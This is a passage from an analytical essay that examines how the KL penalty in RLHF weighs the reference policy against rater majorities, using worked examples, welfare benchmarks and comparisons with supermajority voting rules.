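The claim about the penalty holds if the reference gives every response a nonzero probability, as Horwitz and colleagues assume when they define the regularized game. But at τ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a response only 0.0045% of its reference probability. Training may also depart from the formula for rare responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward, which compares a response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference, is poorly calibrated when the reference probability is small.

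The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because in a two-way contest a view that loses the vote always ends up below its reference share. If a minority's share falls from 10% to 0.55%, a user would have to ask the question about 126 times to have an even chance of seeing the minority's answer at least once.

Suppose a million people each ask once, and their preferences divide in the same way as the first rater pool's. About 5,500 of them are advised to stay. Because the model samples its answers without information about each person's preference, only about 1,100 of those answers go to the 200,000 people who prefer that advice, and the other 4,400 go to people who prefer the opposite. With the second pool, about 62,000 of the 200,000 minority users get the answer they prefer. If the developer sets the model to give only the more likely kind of advice, nobody gets the minority's preferred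 answer in either case.

A view the model rarely expresses can still affect later training, because it can appear among the candidates that raters compare. At a probability of 0.55%, it would appear in about 2% of sets of four.

### The argument that the penalty entrenches a skew

The opposing argument is that the reference policy's leanings reflect who wrote and selected its training text, and nobody voted for them. The KL penalty then gives these leanings a weight that the raters may be unable to overturn.

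Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how such leanings can persist. If the pretrained model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model can learn to reward confidence, which training then reinforces. Casper and colleagues nevertheless label the problem tractable.

Some work treats KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior. This suggests a defense of the penalty, since evidence can overturn a prior. In the preference game, however, adding raters does not strengthen the evidence. The raters' term depends on the fraction who prefer a response, so a 70% majority counts the same among a hundred raters as among a million. At τ = 0.1, reference odds of 9 to 1 are worth 44 extra votes in a pool of a hundred and 440,000 in a pool of a million.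 A Bayesian who treated each rater as an independent source of evidence would give the prior less influence as the pool grew.

The argument that regularization entrenches the existing skew is strong when the penalty is heavy or the reference policy is extreme, but much weaker when the penalty is light and the reference is moderate. If the reference policy favors one response by 9 to 1, reversing that takes 72% of the raters at τ = 0.1 but only 51.8% at τ = 0.008.

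Defenders of the penalty can reply that the raters may not represent the public either. Suppose 60% of the public prefers B, but only 40% of the raters do. Without a penalty, the model never answers B. With a penalty at τ = 0.1, the model answers B 46% of the time if the reference gives B 70%, which is closer to the public's 60%, but only 14% of the time if the reference gives B 30%. The reference can compensate for an unrepresentative sample of raters, but it does so much better when it leans toward the answer they underrepresent. A developer can't assume that it does, because the reference and the raters may share a skew.

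Majorities can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that, under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right if jurors judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 independent jurors, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each juror is right 55% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. Raters who have all read the same false claim are neither independent nor reliable.

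Suppose 60% of raters prefer a common misconception, and the reference gives the correct answer 95% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the model always repeats the misconception. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, it answers correctly 87.5% of the time, but at τ = 0.008 it almost never does. This supports relying on the reference for factual questions where it is known to be more accurate than the raters. It does not justify favoring the reference's leanings on questions of value, which may have no correct answer.

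The KL penalty can also protect a minority from a hostile majority. If 60% of raters enjoy a joke that demeans a minority and the reference policy tells it 1% of the time, the model tells it 2.7% of the time at τ = 0.1, compared with 100% without the penalty. But if the reference policy usually told the joke, the penalty would make it harder for a majority who opposed the joke to remove it.

The best defense of the penalty is that it preserves competence. When Xiao and colleagues removed the reference entirely, a small model produced mostly unreadable text. That is a strong argument for anchoring how the model writes, but the anchor need not also cover which views it expresses. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

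KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_v π(v) ln[π(v)/π_ref(v)] + Σ_v π(v) D_v.

Here π(v) is the total probability of view v, and D_v is again the divergence between the policy's and the reference's wordings of that view. The first sum contains the skew between views, while fluency depends mainly on the second. A developer who could sort responses by view could replace π_ref(v) in the first sum with equal shares and keep the second sum unchanged. If a 20% minority holds a view to which the reference gives 10% probability, this change raises π(v) from 0.55% to 4.7% at τ = 0.1.

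Safety is harder to separate in this way. Safety training makes dangerous content rare in the reference policy, and the first sum keeps it rare. Equalizing the shares of every kind of response would undo that, so someone would have to decide which differences between responses reflect legitimate disagreement and which separate safe responses from dangerous ones.

### Four benchmarks applied to one case

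People who agree on all these calculations can still disagree about whether the penalty helps, because they use different benchmarks. These could be the equilibrium without a penalty, each group's population share, equal welfare for all groups, or the welfare of whichever group is worst off.

Suppose 70% of raters want answer A, which argues for one side of a question, and 30% want answer B, which argues for the other. Each group values the answer it wants at 1 and the other group's at 0. Everybody values answer C, which explains both sides, at 0.6. Raters always choose the answer they value more, so A beats both B and C by 70 to 30, and C beats B by the same margin.

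The next table shows how often the model gives each answer and how much each group benefits on average. The penalized rows use τ = 0.1 and three references, and their equilibria are numerical solutions to the fixed-point equations.

| Policy | A | B | C | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Reference 60% A, 10% B, 30% C | 92% | 2% | 6% | 0.96 | 0.06 |
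| Reference 10% A, 60% B, 30% C | 48% | 21% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Reference 2% A, 90% B, 8% C | 16% | 57% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Population shares | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The minority gains under all three references compared with the equilibrium without a penalty, but only because it gets nothing in that equilibrium and any share counts as a gain. This comparison makes the penalty look protective even when the reference leans heavily toward the majority and the minority gets almost nothing.

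A higher standard is to match each response's frequency to its population share, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls population-proportional alignment. By this standard, B should appear 30% of the time. It appears 2% of the time with the reference that favors A, 21% with the reference that gives B 60%, and 57% with the reference that gives B 90%.

Allocating by population share counts only first choices, so C gets nothing, although no rater ranks it last. When the reference gives B 60%, B appears less often than the minority's population share would warrant, but the minority's utility is 0.40, compared with 0.30 under exact population shares. Most of the minority would presumably prefer that outcome to strict proportionality.

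Equal welfare depends on the gap between the groups' utilities. The gap is 0.90 with the reference that favors A, 0.27 with the one that gives B 60%, and 0.41 in the minority's favor with the one that gives B 90%. Always answering C closes the gap completely, but so would an answer that everybody considered worthless, and a developer who cared only about equality would have no reason to prefer C to that answer.

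The worst-off benchmark, which is the lowest utility of any group, does distinguish them. Always answering C gives the best possible value, 0.60. The three references give 0.06, 0.40 and 0.32. Under the third reference, the worst-off group is the 70% majority, because the reference favors the minority so strongly that the raters can't fully correct it.

MaxMin-RLHF uses this benchmark as its training objective, with a separate reward model for each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* reports that this works poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Its method learns traits that the groups share and improves win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

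In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) instead maximize the product of users' utilities, known as Nash social welfare, which falls to zero if any user gets nothing. In their setting, a learner repeatedly offers two options and observes which one a user prefers. In the example, this objective chooses C 75% of the time and A 25%, for utilities of 0.70 and 0.45. It gives the minority more than its population share would, while still taking the majority's size into account. They also prove that fairness has a drawback, because for some populations any learner's total loss over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

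The comparison data can't show which welfare figures are right. If everybody valued C at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the raters would cast the same votes and the equilibria would not change. But with the reference that gives B 60%, the minority's utility would be about 0.25, less than the 0.30 it would get from population shares. Halpern and colleagues describe research that offers a partial solution. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the population, and a developer could then optimize any welfare measure. The time raters take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

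### The penalty as a supermajority rule

In 1952, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that meets four conditions. The outcome must not depend on who casts which vote (anonymity), and it must reverse if all voters reverse their preferences (neutrality). The rule must also always give a result, and one additional vote for an option must be enough to break a tie in its favor.

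We can apply these conditions to the question of which of two responses the model gives more often. If all raters contribute equally, the regularized game meets every condition except neutrality. Suppose the reference policy gives B 90% of the time, τ is 0.1 and 60% of raters prefer A. The model then answers A 23% of the time. If all the raters switched sides, neutrality would require the model to answer B 23% of the time, but it would answer B 96% of the time. If the reference gives both responses equally often, neutrality holds and the model more often gives the response that most raters prefer.

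Dasgupta and Maskin extend the case for majority rule beyond two options. They show that it is the only rule that meets a longer list of conditions, again including anonymity and neutrality, wherever any rule can.

Supermajority rules break neutrality in a similar way. A proposal needs more than a simple majority to pass, so the status quo can survive with less than half the votes. In the regularized game, the reference's preferred response is treated like the status quo. The table shows the reference odds that set the same threshold as some familiar rules.

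| Rule | Threshold | Reference odds at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster in the US Senate | 60% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Overriding a US president's veto | Two thirds | 5.3 to 1 |
| Ratifying a US constitutional amendment | Three quarters of states | 12 to 1 |

At τ = 0.008, even the 60% threshold would take odds of about 270,000 to 1.

People often defend supermajority rules as a protection for vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg (2013), in *Counting the Many*, argues that they are badly suited to this, and points to the filibuster, which US senators used against civil rights legislation. A later chapter, *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism*, concludes that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and that a minority with a veto is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable. One reason, according to *When Should the Majority Rule?*, is that many of these rules date from transitions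 to democracy, when outgoing elites wanted "political insurance" against elections.

The criticism applies to the reference too. The penalty helps people whose views are common in the training text, who may not be vulnerable. Some of the measured cultural skews favor people in richer countries. Developers also tend to choose τ for stable training and good overall quality, so the size of the majority needed on a contested question is a side effect. Unlike the elites who wanted insurance, the people who wrote the training text did not arrange this advantage for themselves.

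Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* defends departures from neutrality that have a specific justification. Special interests push for government spending, for example, so a higher threshold for spending laws can offset their influence. People who tend to overeat may likewise set themselves a higher bar for eating than for not eating. Schwartzberg also accepts that a bias can be justified in limited cases, such as jury verdicts and certain civil and political rights. By this reasoning, a developer should identify an error that raters are prone to and show that the reference is less prone to it. The factual misconception meets that test, but a taste for confident answers does not if the reference shares it.

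Schwartzberg's examples also show where the comparison with supermajority rules fails. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but the government had required 60%, so nothing changed. In the regularized game with the same threshold and τ = 0.1, a view with 57.7% support would still appear in 44% of answers. A small minority may also gain more from the reference than from a veto. If the reference favors the minority's view 9 to 1, the opposing view needs 72% support at the same τ, so under an equivalent supermajority rule a group with 20% of the vote couldn't block anything. In the game, the group's view would still appear in 31% of answers, and it would appear in 5.7% even if no rater held it.

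In other ways the game is less protective than a legislature. Legislators know the threshold before they vote, while raters see neither τ nor the reference's probabilities, which change from prompt to prompt. A legislative minority can also trade its support on one issue for concessions on another it cares about more. Raters can't do this, because the equilibrium treats each prompt separately.

Schwartzberg would instead keep majority rule but slow it down, for instance by requiring successive majorities with time to deliberate in between. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that this also favors the status quo. Replacing the reference policy after each round of training has a similar effect, since any lasting majority eventually wins but a narrow one takes longer. However, the usual procedure reuses the same preference judgments in every round, so people have no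 chance to reconsider during the delay.

For groups too small to block a decision under any realistic threshold, Schwartzberg prefers a veto on a limited set of questions. In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*, she gave Bullock and Long the example of water rights for an Indigenous group. A developer could build such a veto into the reference policy by giving the vetoed responses zero probability on the relevant prompts, and no majority of raters could then restore them. The developer would still need another way to decide which groups get a veto and which prompts it covers.
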